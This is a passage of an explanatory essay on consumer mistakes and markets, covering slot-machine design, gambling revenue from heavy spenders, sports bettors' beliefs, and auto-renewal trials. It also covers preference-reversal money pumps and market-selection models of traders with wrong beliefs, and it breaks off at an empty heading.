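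Online casinos can also offer auto-play, which lets a player set the stake and the number of spins, then runs the spins without further button presses. Jonsson, Carlbring and Lindner switched this feature on for a set period on 40 games at a real Swedish casino and concluded that it probably increased total gambling (*Offering an auto-play feature likely increases total gambling activity at online slot-machines*, 2024).

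### Losses that look like wins

Older slot machines had a single line of symbols to bet on, but newer ones can have 20 or more. Suppose a player bets 5 cents on each of 20 lines, and one line pays 30 cents. The machine plays a fanfare and adds 30 cents to the balance. But the spin cost $1, so the player has lost 70 cents.

Psychologists call this a loss disguised as a win. *Losses Disguised as Wins Affect Game Selection on Multiline Slots* explains that people tend to bet on every available line and then see more disguised losses than real wins. It also describes a 2010 experiment by Dixon and colleagues, who measured how well novices' skin conducted electricity as they played. Sweat makes skin conduct better, so conductance is a rough measure of excitement. The novices responded as strongly to disguised losses as to wins, and less to ordinary losses.

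Later studies found that at least some players do count these spins as wins, which their excitement alone doesn't prove. The celebratory sound seems to contribute. Scarfe, Stange and Dixon (2020), in *Measuring Gamblers’ Behaviour*, replaced it with a negative sound after disguised losses. Players normally pause after a win before they spin again. With the negative sound, their pauses after disguised losses became more like those after ordinary losses.

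A simulated slot game shows how large the miscount could be. In *Could the provision of multiple game themes be a neglected gambling product*, Newall, Hayes and colleagues (2025) programmed a fixed series of 100 spins with 44 ordinary losses, 30 disguised losses and 26 wins. Someone who played the full series and counted every payout as a win would think they had won 56 times, more than twice the true number, while losing their whole £5. The 990 British slot players in the experiment could keep the £5 or gamble it. About a quarter never played, and only ten made all 100 spins.

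### Near misses

A near miss is a loss that looks close to a win, such as two cherries and a lemon. *Gambling Near-Misses Enhance Motivation to Gamble and Recruit Win-Related Brain Circuitry* (Clark, Lawrence et al., 2009) studied its effect using a simple slot machine. On each turn, either the player or the computer picked one of six symbols, and then a reel spun. The player won 50p if the reel stopped on the chosen symbol, which happened one time in six. It stopped one position away a third of the time (a near miss) and further away half the time (a full miss). Both kinds of miss paid nothing.

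Forty volunteers rated how pleased they were with each result and how much they wanted to continue. When they had picked the symbol themselves, near misses pleased them less than full misses but made them want to play more. When the computer had picked it, near misses did not make them want to play more. Another 15 volunteers played in a brain scanner, and near misses increased activity in some of the areas that also responded to wins.

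Clark and colleagues think people treat near misses as evidence of skill. In target practice, a shot that barely misses suggests the shooter is improving and should keep going. A slot machine player has no skill to improve but may respond in the same way, particularly if they made the choice.

Attempts to repeat the finding have had mixed results. Palmer (2022), in *The near-miss effect in online slot-machine gambling*, again found that near misses made people want to continue. They also led to faster play and larger bets, but participants found them more pleasant than full misses, the reverse of the earlier result. Pisklak, Yong and Spetch (2019), in *The Near-Miss Effect in Slot Machines*, found no sign that near misses kept pigeons or people playing. A scratch-card experiment listed by FORRT, a project that tracks replications, found that near misses increased the urge to gamble but not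 the number of cards people bought. There is therefore better evidence that near misses increase people's stated desire to gamble than that they increase spending.

Game design may also explain less about gambling behavior than critics of gambling assume. Newall and colleagues cite a study of more than 40,000 customers of an online casino in which eight features of the games accounted for only 7.7 percent of the variation in how many bets people made. A feature could still strongly affect the small group of players who supply most of the industry's revenue.

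### Where the revenue comes from

*The Dependence of Online Gambling Businesses on High-Spending Customers* (Forrest and McHale, 2024) uses a year of records for about 140,000 British accounts at seven online operators. The top 10 percent of customers supplied 79 percent of revenue, and the top 5 percent just over two-thirds, according to Vixio's *UK Study Affirms Online Gambling Dependence On High-Rollers*. By these figures, the average customer in the top 5 percent brought in nearly 40 times as much revenue as the average customer outside it. Focus Gaming News reports that customers in the top 10 percent each staked at least £4,568 in the year.

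Such figures depend on how researchers treat people who win. Suppose a casino has ten customers. Two lose $100 each, seven lose $10 each, and one wins $90. The casino earns $180, so the two biggest losers supply 111 percent of its revenue. Some economists avoid shares above 100 percent by counting winners' losses as zero. Forrest and McHale object that a heavy gambler who happens to win one year is still valuable to a casino, since it can expect to make money from them the next year.

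Some gamblers are rich, so heavy spending doesn't prove that they are making a mistake. In sports betting, the most active customers also lose a smaller share of what they stake, perhaps because they know more. But heavy spending is one of the strongest correlates of gambling harm. NatCen, a British research institute that analysed the same accounts, found that the most deprived fifth of areas supplied 25 percent of losses on casino games, slots and bingo, while the least deprived fifth supplied 15 percent.

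British operators used to court their biggest customers with VIP schemes. At one time, seven in ten of the regulator's enforcement cases against online operators involved VIPs or other very large spenders, according to Racing Post's *Bookmakers could face ban on VIP status for big-spending customers*. These schemes have since shrunk by 90 percent, and Vixio reports that VIPs now supply only about 3 percent of revenue. But operators can depend on heavy gamblers without giving them VIP status.

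### Entertainment, wrong beliefs or conflicting plans

Three hypothetical people each lose $48 in an hour at a slot machine. Ann knew roughly what it would cost and thinks the evening was worth it. Ben expected to break even and would have stayed at home if he had known the odds. Cara knew the odds and had planned to stop after losing $10, but kept playing, as a present-biased person might.

The casino earns the same from all three, but only Cara acts against her own plans. Ann has made no mistake, and Ben is like the bank customer who overlooks the overdraft fee. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to ask gamblers how much they expect to lose and whether they would pay to restrain themselves.

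Brown, Grasley and Guido (2025), in *Do Sports Bettors Need Consumer Protection?*, studied 444 frequent sports bettors in the United States, who shared their betting account records and answered three surveys over two months. On average, the bettors predicted that they would break even over the next 30 days, but they lost 7.5 cents of every dollar they bet. Paying bettors for accurate predictions did not change what they predicted, which suggests that they weren't just boasting.

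The bettors were most mistaken about parlays, which pay only if several results all happen. Suppose a bookmaker pays $1.91 on a winning $1 bet on a fair coin toss, which gives the bookmaker an edge of 4.5 percent. A $1 parlay on four tosses at those odds pays 1.91<sup>4</sup> = $13.31, but it wins only one time in 16, so the edge rises to about 17 percent. Bettors who put a large share of their money on parlays overestimated their returns by 18 cents per dollar more than those who put a small share on them.

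Brown and colleagues measured conflict between plans and actions by offering a bonus for betting less over the next 30 days, worth 2 cents for every dollar not bet. People content with their own betting should value the bonus at a little less than it pays, because earning it means giving up some bets they enjoy. Brown and colleagues calculated that such people would value it at $15.72 on average. The participants valued it at $17.58, which is $1.86 more, and expected it to reduce their betting by $274. They were therefore willing to pay about 0.7 cents for each dollar they expected it to stop them from betting.

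By these estimates, wrong beliefs about their chances of winning distorted the bettors' choices about ten times as much as poor self-control did. The bettors also predicted fairly accurately how much they would bet, unlike the gym members who overestimated how often they would exercise.

These results may not apply to slot machines, where fewer people think skill matters. The participants were also richer and better educated than most frequent sports bettors, and scored much lower on a test for problem gambling, so both problems are probably worse among frequent bettors in general.

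Some bettors fit more than one description. 81 percent of participants said betting made sport more fun to watch, 39 percent said they bet because they win money on average, and 20 percent thought they bet too much.

### Asking to be stopped

Cara might ask a casino to refuse her bets for a set period, which is called self-exclusion. Ann would have no reason to do this, and neither would Ben if he expected to break even. Demand for self-exclusion is therefore some evidence that people's plans and actions conflict. In the British account data, 2.3 percent of accounts used self-exclusion and about 22 percent used a milder option, deposit limits, according to SBC News' *GambleAware study recognises deep contrasts of UK online gambling* (2021).

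These figures don't show how common the conflict is. People who overestimate their self-control won't ask for help, and others may use a deposit limit only to keep to a budget. Some who want help may find the tools too rigid. Brown and colleagues asked half of their bettors to choose a weekly limit, but allowed them to set it too high to have any effect. Many of those who wanted to bet less set such a limit, and their answers suggest that they wanted flexibility.

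*Gambling Harm-Minimisation Tools and Their Impact on Gambling Behaviour* reports that self-exclusion helps some gamblers, but that many break their own exclusions and operators often overlook the breaches. Operators have little commercial reason to enforce every exclusion strictly, because they would lose revenue from people who still want to bet.

Brown and colleagues also tested a remedy for people like Ben. They showed half the participants their actual past results, as some bookmakers' apps now do, but this did not make their predictions more realistic. The bettors already remembered their past losses and, if anything, slightly overestimated them, but they expected to do better in future. Perhaps they put their losses down to bad luck and their wins down to skill.

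### Household finances after legalisation

In 2018, the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that had kept sports betting illegal in most of the United States. States then legalised it at different times, so economists can compare households in states that had legalised it with similar households elsewhere.

Sports Law Expert's *Sports Betting Boom* (2025) describes a study of more than 700,000 gamblers in 11 states, in which legalisation increased gambling spending by 369 percent. Some of the increase may be money that people used to bet in cash or illegally, which wouldn't appear in the same records.

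*Gambling Away Stability* (Baker, Balthrop and colleagues, 2025) used bank and card records from 230,000 households, about 8 percent of which bet on sports. It found that each dollar of betting reduced a household's net investments by about a dollar. Front Office Sports reported that an earlier draft put the reduction at just over two dollars, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Households with little money to spare also ran up more credit-card debt and overdrew their accounts more often, so some of them probably paid bank fees on top of their betting losses.

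Baker and colleagues found that households paid for sports betting out of savings rather than by spending less on other gambling or consumption. *Wagering the Bread Money* finds that legalisation made working-age adults without a college degree 2.1 percent less likely to have enough food, and that the effect lasted three to five months in each American football season.

These studies measure harm rather than inconsistency. A household might knowingly save less to pay for something it enjoys, though this explanation is less convincing when the household is overdrawn. The studies can't show whether people would have made the same choice if they had known what it would cost.

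### Accounts that win

A bookmaker that sets the wrong odds on a match can lose money repeatedly to a skilled bettor who exploits the error, a risk that a slot machine's owner does not face. British bookmakers limit such customers' bets or close their accounts.

Andrew Rhodes, then chief executive of Britain's Gambling Commission, reported in *Commercial restrictions by betting operators* (2025) that some of the largest online betting firms had restricted 643,779 of 14.9 million active accounts, or 4.31 percent. Of the restricted accounts, 46.78 percent had made a profit over their lifetime, compared with 25.42 percent of all active accounts. These figures imply that the firms had restricted about 8 percent of winning accounts and 3 percent of losing ones.

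The most common restriction is a lower maximum stake. In more than half of these cases, the firm cut the maximum to less than a tenth of what other customers could bet. If the normal limit on a match is £500, a customer restricted to 1 percent can bet only £5. Firms had closed about half of the restricted accounts.

Even so, firms left more than nine in ten winning accounts unrestricted, and about half of the accounts they restricted were losing money. One likely reason is that most people who are ahead after a few bets are merely lucky, so bookmakers do better to look for signs of skill in the bets themselves. Rhodes cautions that the data don't fully explain why firms restrict particular accounts. But if firms are singling out skilled bettors, they turn away their most accurate customers and keep those who lose.

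A bank customer who learns to avoid overdraft fees can keep a cheap account, but a bettor who learns to judge odds accurately can profit only until the bookmaker notices and excludes them. The remaining customers are then less accurate on average, even if nobody has become worse at betting.

The Gambling Commission allows firms to restrict successful bettors. Rhodes writes that "Being a successful bettor is not a protected characteristic in discrimination law", though he wants firms to warn customers before they deposit money. He also worries that restrictions lead people to use illegal bookmakers or open accounts in other names. In Racing Post's *Betting account restrictions on the rise*, a survey of almost 10,000 bettors, 31.9 percent said a firm had restricted them in the past year, up from 25.6 percent in 2023. People with a grievance may have been more likely to answer.

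### The industry's case and the rules

David Forman, head of research at the American Gaming Association, a gambling industry trade group, said in 2024 that bettors see sports betting as entertainment, not as an investment, according to Brown and colleagues. The survey by Brown and colleagues partly supports him, since most participants said betting made sport more fun. But the average participant expected betting to cost them nothing.

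The industry also warns that taxes and restrictions drive customers to illegal operators. When Brown and colleagues paid people to bet less, only about 4 percent of the reduction moved to illegal betting, though that figure covers a short period and relies on bettors' own reports. Brown and colleagues estimate that a tax of about 5 cents on each dollar bet would best offset the mistakes they measured and would reduce betting by 31 percent. The average American tax in 2023 was less than half as high.

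Britain regulates the games more directly. Under rules from 2021, each spin on an online slot must last at least 2.5 seconds, and operators cannot celebrate a payout smaller than the stake as a win. In 2025, Britain also capped stakes at £5 a spin, or £2 for people aged 18 to 24. A player making the maximum 1,440 spins an hour at £5 each, with an 8 percent house edge, would still lose an average of £576 an hour, or about £230 at £2 a spin.

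Some other countries instead limit how much a customer can deposit or lose over a week or month. Forrest and McHale list a German limit of €1,000 a month on deposits for online sports betting, which applies across all licensed firms, and a Finnish limit of €2,000 a month on losses at online slots. A Belgian limit of €200 a week applies to each website separately, so a customer can get around it by opening an account on another site. Forrest and McHale warn that strict limits could threaten the survival of licensed firms if much of their revenue comes from people who would exceed the limits, or if those people move to unlicensed sites.

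## Whether paying for mistakes makes people more consistent

In the first of Grace's routes from losses to coherence, the person who loses money notices and changes their behavior. Suppose a woman takes a free newspaper trial, plans to cancel before the first payment, and then pays for six months before she cancels. She might become more consistent, so that the next time she plans to cancel, she does. She might instead become sophisticated, meaning that she still puts off cancelling but now expects to, so she refuses any trial that renews automatically. Or she might only learn to avoid this newspaper's trial, and make the same mistake with a streaming service a month later.

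She stops paying the newspaper in all three cases, so anyone who sees only that can't tell which change she made.

### Money pumps in the laboratory

Preference reversal is a common inconsistency that makes people easy to money-pump. Psychologists first reported it in 1968, and Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007) studied it in *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept* with two bets. The safer bet gave an 81 percent chance of £4, and the riskier one gave a 19 percent chance of £18. Many people choose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one, and far fewer do the opposite.

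Suppose someone prefers the safer of two bets but values it at £3.30 and the riskier one at £5. A dealer can buy the safer bet from them for £3.30, sell them the riskier one for £5, and then offer to swap the safer bet for the riskier one. They accept, and end up with the bet they started with and £1.70 less.

People whose prices contradict their choices don't always agree that they've made a mistake. In the Lichtenstein–Slovic interview transcript, the interviewee priced one bet at 550 points and another at 400 but firmly preferred the second. When the interviewer called this contradictory, the interviewee replied, "Maybe it's just that I like to go with the sure thing," and resisted lowering the 550. The interviewer then suggested a money pump game.

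Chu and Chu (1990), in *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*, made people pay for these reversals. As Loomes and colleagues describe it, anyone whose choices and prices conflicted had to go through a cycle of losing trades. People soon stopped giving answers that the experimenters could exploit. What they learned carried over to new pairs of bets, where they also avoided reversals.

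In later experiments, Todd Cherry, Jason Shogren and a colleague found that the lesson carried over to imaginary choices about experiences such as seeing a grizzly bear, where nobody could lose money. Cherry and Shogren then explained money pumps using made-up examples, without taking anyone's money. This had similar effects, so people apparently didn't need to pay for the mistake as long as someone pointed it out, which an ordinary seller has little reason to do.

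It is also unclear whether people started checking their prices against their choices or just picked up a rule against paying much for long shots. They mainly lowered their prices for the riskier bet, and they went on to put lower prices on other long shots too. The rule would remove the conflict between their prices and their choices, but it would also lower the prices of people whose answers had been consistent all along.

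Loomes and colleagues doubt that these experiments reveal much about ordinary shopping. People in the laboratory lost money within minutes of their mistake, so the connection was hard to miss. In everyday life, money pumps this obvious are mostly confidence tricks, and the researchers think people avoid those more through simple habits, such as ignoring unsolicited offers, than through consistent preferences.

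### Markets without a money pump

In an ordinary market, a mistake costs money only some of the time. Suppose a buyer values a bet at £4 but bids £5 for it in an auction where everyone who buys pays the same market price. If the price is £4.50, the buyer overpays by 50p and has a reason to bid less next time. If the price is £3, the buyer pays less than the bet is worth to them, and if it is £5.50, they don't buy, so in both cases the mistake costs them nothing. The market discipline hypothesis, as Loomes and colleagues call it, is that people correct only the errors that have cost them money.

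They tested it on 175 students, who bid for and sold the two bets in groups of five or seven. Each auction ran for six rounds, and after each round the students learned the price and whether they had traded. At the end, the students chose between the two bets. Loomes and colleagues tracked preference reversals and another anomaly, in which people demand much more to sell something than they would pay to buy it.

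| | Round 1 | Round 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap between selling and buying values, riskier bet | £1.65 | £0.20 |
| Average gap between selling and buying values, safer bet | £0.38 | £0.15 |
| Students whose selling values contradicted their choice | 59 | 61 |
| Students whose buying values contradicted their choice | 49 | 53 |

The table shows the gaps for the traders whose bids set the market price. By the sixth round, they were too small to distinguish from zero. Across all 175 students, the gaps had shrunk but not disappeared. The hypothesis predicts this, because a mistaken bid far from the market price usually costs the bidder nothing. But as many students as before put a higher value on the bet they did not choose.

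Loomes and colleagues suggest that the two anomalies have different causes. Some sellers ask for too much because they treat an auction like haggling, and they can learn from a lost sale that this doesn't work. Preference reversals may come from how people calculate a price. For example, they might start from the £18 prize and not reduce it enough for the small chance of winning. Students learned the price of each bet from the auction, but not that their own prices conflicted with their choice.

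This experiment can't settle the matter for all markets, because the students traded for only an hour and nobody played out a bet. James Cox and David Grether had earlier found that reversals became less lopsided over repeated auctions. But people in their experiment also moved their prices towards the market prices they had just seen, which could explain the change.

### Learning a preference or following a price

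*Do anomalies disappear in repeated markets?* (Loomes, Starmer and Sugden, 2003) gives two explanations for why anomalies fade. People may be learning to act on preferences they already had, or they may be adjusting their answers towards the market price, which the paper calls shaping. The experiment found direct evidence of shaping.

Jack Knetsch and colleagues ran repeated auctions for coffee mugs in groups of ten. When the second-highest bid set the price for buyers and the second-lowest offer set it for sellers, bids rose and selling offers fell over the rounds, so the gap between them narrowed. When the ninth bid or offer set the price instead, people saw different prices for the same mugs, and bids fell while selling offers rose. The first kind of auction alone would suggest that experience makes people more consistent, but the second would suggest the opposite.

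Isoni, Brooks and colleagues (2016), in *Do markets reveal preferences or shape them?*, also found that people's valuations changed with the prices they expected and saw. People in such a market might come to give similar, orderly answers without understanding their own preferences any better.

Losses can also make people overcorrect. *Market experience eliminates some anomalies--and creates new ones* found little evidence that people followed market prices, but strong evidence that they lowered their bids after bad outcomes. Limited experience removed the usual preference reversals. With more experience, people began to make the opposite mistake of undervaluing the riskier bet.

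Repeated losses could cause this. A bet with a 19 percent chance of winning loses about four times out of five. Suppose someone would choose this bet over a safer one, but lowers their price for it after every loss. If they started by overpricing it, the first few cuts make the price more accurate. But a loss doesn't show whether the price is already low enough, so they keep cutting as the bet keeps losing, and eventually they price it below the safer one.

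### Experienced traders

Economists have found that people who receive one of two items at random tend to keep it, whichever it is, a pattern called the endowment effect. If owning an item did not change how much people wanted it, about half would swap, because they would have received the item they liked less. In 2003, the economist John List published a field experiment with collectors and dealers, including people who traded sports cards. He found no significant endowment effect among the most experienced traders, who typically made at least six trades a month and had done so for several years.

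This could have been because people who dislike giving things up don't become dealers. List compared that explanation with the effect of experience and concluded that experience played a significant part. *Does Market Experience Eliminate Market Anomalies?* (List, 2011) tested the effect of experience more directly by giving people market experience as part of the experiment, and found that experience alone could remove the anomaly.

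List also reported that his 2003 results extended beyond the two marketplaces he had studied, so the traders had apparently learned something more general than the right price for a particular card. Engelmann and Hollard (2010), in *Reconsidering the Effect of Market Experience on the “Endowment Effect”*, distinguish uncertainty about which item one prefers from uncertainty about trading itself, and conjecture that the second matters more. For example, a person who worries about being cheated may keep an item even though they prefer the other one. On this account, experience makes people comfortable with trading and may not change their preferences at all.

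Experience in a market can rid traders of one anomaly but not another. Loomes and colleagues cite another study in which List found that professional card dealers sometimes valued a set of cards less when it included extra cards. For example, someone making this mistake would pay less for ten good cards and three poor ones than for the ten good cards alone.

### Credit-card fees and payday loans

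Credit card late fees are a good test of whether people learn from losses outside the laboratory, because each fee is a charge for a particular mistake. In *Learning in the Credit Card Market*, a 2008 working paper, Sumit Agarwal and colleagues studied late fees, cash-advance fees and fees for exceeding a credit limit in about four million monthly statements. Paying a fee made a customer about 40 percent less likely to pay one the following month. Monthly fees fell by about 75 percent over the first three years of an account.

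But Agarwal and colleagues estimated that what customers had learned faded by at least 10 percent a month. At that rate, about 28 percent of it would remain after a year.

These customers were learning to avoid a particular charge. A late fee might make someone watch the due date for a few months, or set up an automatic payment that prevents late fees for good. Neither response would make that person more careful with a gym contract. Many of these customers may only have been inattentive.

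Payday loans are a better test of present bias. These are small, expensive loans due on the borrower's next payday, and many people borrow again soon after repaying one. In *Are High-Interest Loans Predatory?*, Hunt Allcott and colleagues asked customers of a large payday lender to predict whether they would borrow again. The least experienced quarter underestimated their chances of doing so, but the other three quarters were right on average. The researchers also surveyed specialists, who had expected borrowers to be far too optimistic.

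But the experienced borrowers still borrowed. Customers were also willing to pay extra for an incentive to avoid future loans, which implies that they expected to borrow more than they wanted to. They were therefore closer to sophisticated than consistent. They may have learned to forecast their borrowing from repeated loans, but the comparison is between different people, and those who forecast badly may have been less likely to remain customers.

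Repeated borrowing lets people compare what they expected with what they did, but it doesn't give them more money before payday.

### Readers who refused automatic renewal

Earlier studies looked at gym members and subscribers who had already signed up, so they missed anyone who foresaw the problem and stayed away. Miller, Sahni and Strulov-Shlain (2026), in *Sophisticated Consumers with Inertia*, included these people by running an experiment on 1,389,869 readers who reached the paywall of a large European newspaper between May and August 2018. They followed subscriptions until April 2020.

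Each reader saw one of several trial offers, which lasted two or four weeks and were free or cost €0.99. Some trials turned into a paid subscription unless the reader cancelled, and others ended unless the reader chose to continue. According to the experiment's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, readers whose trial was about to end received an email about five days beforehand and could renew by clicking a link. Cancelling took more effort, since readers had to call, write a letter or email, or use a contact page. After the trial, every subscription cost €19.99 a month for two months and €34.99 a month after that.

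During the trial period, about 34 in 10,000 readers who saw an offer that ended automatically took some kind of subscription. About 22 in 10,000 did so among those who saw an offer that renewed automatically, which is 35 percent fewer. Miller and colleagues estimate that automatic renewal put off as many readers as raising the trial price by about €4 would have.

Suppose a reader thinks the newspaper is worth €10 a month. A free month's trial is then worth €10 to them. But if they have an 85 percent chance each month of failing to cancel, they can also expect to lose about €118 on payments after the trial:

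0.85 × 10 + 0.85² × 10 + (0.85³ + 0.85⁴ + …) × 25 ≈ 118.

A reader who has not yet cancelled loses about €10 in each of the first two paid months and €25 in every later month. A naive reader takes the trial because they expect to cancel in time, while a sophisticated reader turns it down. If the trial ended automatically, both would take it.

The 85 percent comes from the behaviour of readers who accepted automatic renewal. At that rate, 38 percent of the people who want to leave are still paying after six months and 14 percent after a year. Those who stayed often made little use of the newspaper. In the two weeks after the €0.99 two-week trial, 85 of the 182 people who had accepted automatic renewal had a subscription, compared with 75 of the 475 people whose trial ended automatically. Among these subscribers, 49 percent of those with automatic renewal visited the newspaper's website in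 those two weeks, compared with 91 percent of those whose trial had ended automatically.

For several months after the trial, automatic renewal increased the time readers spent subscribed by between 20 and 38 percent, even though fewer had joined. The effect then shrank, and after about a year it reversed. From the offer until 20 months after the trial, automatic renewal reduced the number of people who ever subscribed by 23 percent and the number who subscribed at any time after the trial by 7 percent.

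Some readers who were likely to value the newspaper highly stayed away long after the trial, even though they could by then buy the same subscriptions as everyone else. Miller and colleagues call this "spite" and think the offer may have lowered these readers' opinion of the newspaper. If so, part of the long-term loss came from distrust rather than from readers' forecasts of their own inertia.

Miller and colleagues also built a model to estimate how many readers foresaw their inertia. About 46 percent of readers were prone to inertia, and only about 8 percent of those were naive, meaning they didn't foresee it. When the sample was chosen in other ways, the naive share rose to as much as 17 percent. Naive readers were up to five times as common among those who accepted automatic renewal as in the whole population. Studies of existing customers can therefore overstate how naive people in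 general are.

The division between naive and sophisticated readers is less certain than the fall in subscriptions. The main model treats each inert reader as either fully aware or completely unaware of their inertia, which leaves out people who expect some inertia but too little. An article by Stanford Graduate School of Business about an earlier draft said that more than 40 percent of the people concerned did not foresee their inertia, and put the monthly chance of failing to cancel at 72 percent. The 35 percent fall in take-up doesn't depend on the model, because it comes from directly comparing readers who were randomly shown different offers.

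The readers who turned down automatic renewal presumably still expected that they would fail to cancel, so they had not become more consistent. They avoided unwanted payments by giving up a trial that many of them would have enjoyed. The offer was for people who had never paid this newspaper's full monthly price, so they must have applied something they knew about themselves, or about subscriptions in general, to a new contract.

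The experiment can't show where this knowledge came from. Miller and colleagues suggest people partly learn it from experience. When they let the monthly chance of failing to cancel differ between the two groups, they estimated it at 90 percent for sophisticated readers and 48 percent for naive ones. People who forget most often may have had the most chances to find out they forget. But the true figure for naive readers could plausibly be anywhere from 14 to 84 percent, so this is only weak evidence.

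The newspaper's own incentive to change was also weak. By the end of the experiment, automatic renewal had still brought in about 2.5 cents more per reader who saw the offer, though the difference was no longer statistically significant after 16 months. A publisher would have a reason to let trials end automatically if it cared about its number of subscribers, but not if it cared only about subscription revenue.

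### When losses teach

People learn most easily from losses that come often. If people forget 10 percent of a lesson each month, someone who pays a fee every three months still remembers about 73 percent of it when the next fee arrives, compared with 28 percent for someone who pays once a year. A seller that moves its customers from monthly to annual renewal therefore gives them longer to forget the last unwanted payment.

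People must also be able to tell that they have lost money. A late fee appears as a separate line on a credit-card bill, but a subscription costs the same whether or not the customer uses it. The newspaper could have added a line to its bills showing how many articles the subscriber had read. Sellers can also make losses harder to notice, as when a slot machine plays a fanfare for a payout smaller than the stake.

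Finally, people have to connect the loss with what they did. The sports bettors in Brown and colleagues' study remembered their losses but may have blamed bad luck, which would have given them no reason to change how they bet. Someone who pays for an unwanted subscription might blame the company and sign up for a similar contract elsewhere. In Chu and Chu's experiment, by contrast, people lost money a few minutes after giving conflicting answers, and nothing else could have caused the loss.

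Sellers can stop people from using what they know about themselves, even if they can't easily make them forget it. The newspaper told readers the terms of the trial before they signed up, so those who expected to forget to cancel could refuse. If the FTC's account of Amazon's small print is right, a shopper who knew they were bad at cancelling subscriptions could still have joined Prime without realising it.

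## Whether markets drive out those who choose badly

If the same people keep losing money to others who choose better, their mistakes will have less and less influence on prices, even if they learn nothing from their losses. Alchian and Friedman made a similar argument about firms. Economists who apply the argument to investors call it the market selection hypothesis, and they have worked out when it holds.

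### Betting on a biased coin

*Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (Blume and Easley, 2008) illustrates the hypothesis with traders who bet repeatedly on an event with two outcomes. The event could be the toss of a coin that lands heads 60 percent of the time. One trader knows this, the other thinks the coin is fair, and neither ever changes their mind. Both have logarithmic utility and are equally patient, so each spends the same fixed share of their wealth every period and bets the rest on heads and tails in proportion to the probabilities they believe are right.

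If each has $100 to bet, the accurate trader puts $60 on heads and $40 on tails, and the other puts $50 on each. They split the $200 in proportion to how much each bet on the winning side. If the coin lands heads, the accurate trader gets 60/110 of the $200, or $109.09, and the other gets $90.91. If it lands tails, the accurate trader gets $88.89 and the other gets $111.11.

Each head therefore multiplies the mistaken trader's wealth, relative to the accurate trader's, by 0.5/0.6, and each tail multiplies it by 0.5/0.4. The average change in the logarithm of this ratio is

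0.6 ln(0.5/0.6) + 0.4 ln(0.5/0.4) ≈ −0.020

per toss. At that rate, the ratio typically halves in about 34 tosses and falls to a thousandth in about 344. Luck still matters over shorter periods, and the mistaken trader has about a one in four chance of being ahead after 34 tosses.

Traders who make smaller mistakes lose relative wealth much more slowly. A trader who thinks the chance of heads is 55 percent is wrong by half as much but takes about 136 tosses to lose half their relative wealth, which at one bet a year is longer than anyone lives.

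The price of a claim that pays $1 on heads is the average of the traders' beliefs, weighted by their wealth. It starts at 55 cents, typically reaches about 57 cents after 34 tosses, and approaches 60 cents in the long run. Blume and Easley show that the price follows the same formula as the forecast of someone who revises their beliefs correctly after every toss, although neither trader learns anything.

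Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, proved more generally that among equally patient traders who choose how much to save, those who predict accurately become the most prosperous and drive out those who don't. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, extended this to a broad class of economies with complete markets, where people can bet on or insure against every possible event. In these economies, attitudes to risk don't affect who survives.

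Here, a trader is driven out when their consumption falls towards zero. This can happen even to someone with a steady income, because in a complete market they can sell their future pay to finance their bets. Few real workers can sell a lifetime of wages, and bankruptcy law often protects those who borrow too much.

### When the mistaken trader wins

A trader can make up for wrong beliefs by saving more. Blume and Easley's survival index combines the two. If δ is a trader's patience and *D* is the average loss per period from inaccurate beliefs, measured in logarithms, the index is

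ln δ − D.

If one trader has a lower index than another, that trader's share of wealth eventually shrinks toward zero. With logarithmic utility, δ is also the share of wealth a trader keeps invested. Suppose the accurate trader keeps 95 percent invested and the one who thinks the coin is fair keeps 98 percent. Their indices are −0.051 and −0.040, so the accurate trader's wealth relative to the other's halves about every 63 tosses. The price of a claim on heads ends up at 50 cents, which is wrong because the coin isn't fair.

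If markets are incomplete, a trader with accurate beliefs may have no way to bet against another trader's mistake. In an example by Blume and Easley, two equally patient traders can buy only one asset, which doubles their money each period. One of them wrongly believes that the asset triples their money. With the preferences in the example, the accurate trader saves a quarter of their wealth each period and the optimist saves three-eighths. Both earn the same return, so the ratio of the optimist's wealth to the accurate trader's grows by half each period. If they start with equal wealth, the accurate trader has about 2.5 percent of the total after nine periods. If they could also bet on the asset's return, the optimist would lose those bets.

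Noise traders, who trade on worthless information, are a third exception. *Noise Trader Risk in Financial Markets* (De Long, Shleifer and colleagues, 1989) found that they can earn higher average returns than rational investors. *The Survival of Noise Traders in Financial Markets* (De Long, Shleifer and colleagues, 1991) argued that noise traders who misjudge risk can come to own most of the wealth.

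For example, suppose an investment is equally likely each year to gain 80 percent or lose 50 percent. Three investors each put a fixed share of their wealth into it and keep the rest in cash. The last column of the table shows each investor's yearly growth if they have as many good years as bad ones.

| Share of wealth invested | Average return per year | Typical growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5% | 1.3% |
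| 50% | 7.5% | 2.5% |
| 100% | 15% | −5.1% |

A cautious investor who understands the risk might invest 10 percent. Someone who underestimates it and invests 50 percent will typically become richer. But the investor with the highest average return will typically turn $1 into half a cent after 100 years. A few extremely lucky outcomes bring the average to more than $1 million.

Blume and Easley therefore object that a high average return doesn't ensure survival. They also point out that the 1991 model fixes prices in advance. If noise traders came to dominate a market, their mistakes would affect its prices, and rational investors might profit by trading against them. De Long and colleagues also argued that a few lucky noise traders could grow rich enough to increase the whole group's share of wealth. Blume and Easley show that this argument holds only with infinitely many traders, because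 in any finite group the good luck eventually ends.

The survival results also depend on the standard model's assumption that a single number determines both how much people dislike risk and how readily they move spending from one year to another. Recursive preferences separate the two. Borovička (2020), in *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics with Heterogeneous Beliefs under Recursive Preferences*, found that with these preferences, traders with less accurate beliefs can survive or even dominate under many plausible assumptions.

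Borovička (2013), an earlier version of the paper, explains why. When one trader has become very poor, the other's beliefs determine prices. The poor trader thinks these prices are wrong and expects to profit from them. If that expectation makes the poor trader save more, the extra saving can outweigh the losses from bad investments.

QuantEcon's *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics under Recursive Preferences*, a lecture on the paper, gives formulas for how fast each trader's wealth grows. Suppose the economy's yearly growth has a standard deviation of 2 percent, both traders have a risk aversion of 5, and one of them overestimates yearly growth by half a percentage point. In the standard model, the optimist's wealth grows about 0.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the accurate trader's, so the optimist's share of total wealth shrinks toward zero. If both traders are much more willing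 to shift spending between years, with an elasticity of 1.5 instead of the 0.2 that the standard model requires, whichever trader is very poor gains on the other by about 0.8 percentage points a year, so both survive.

### Accuracy and saving without consistency

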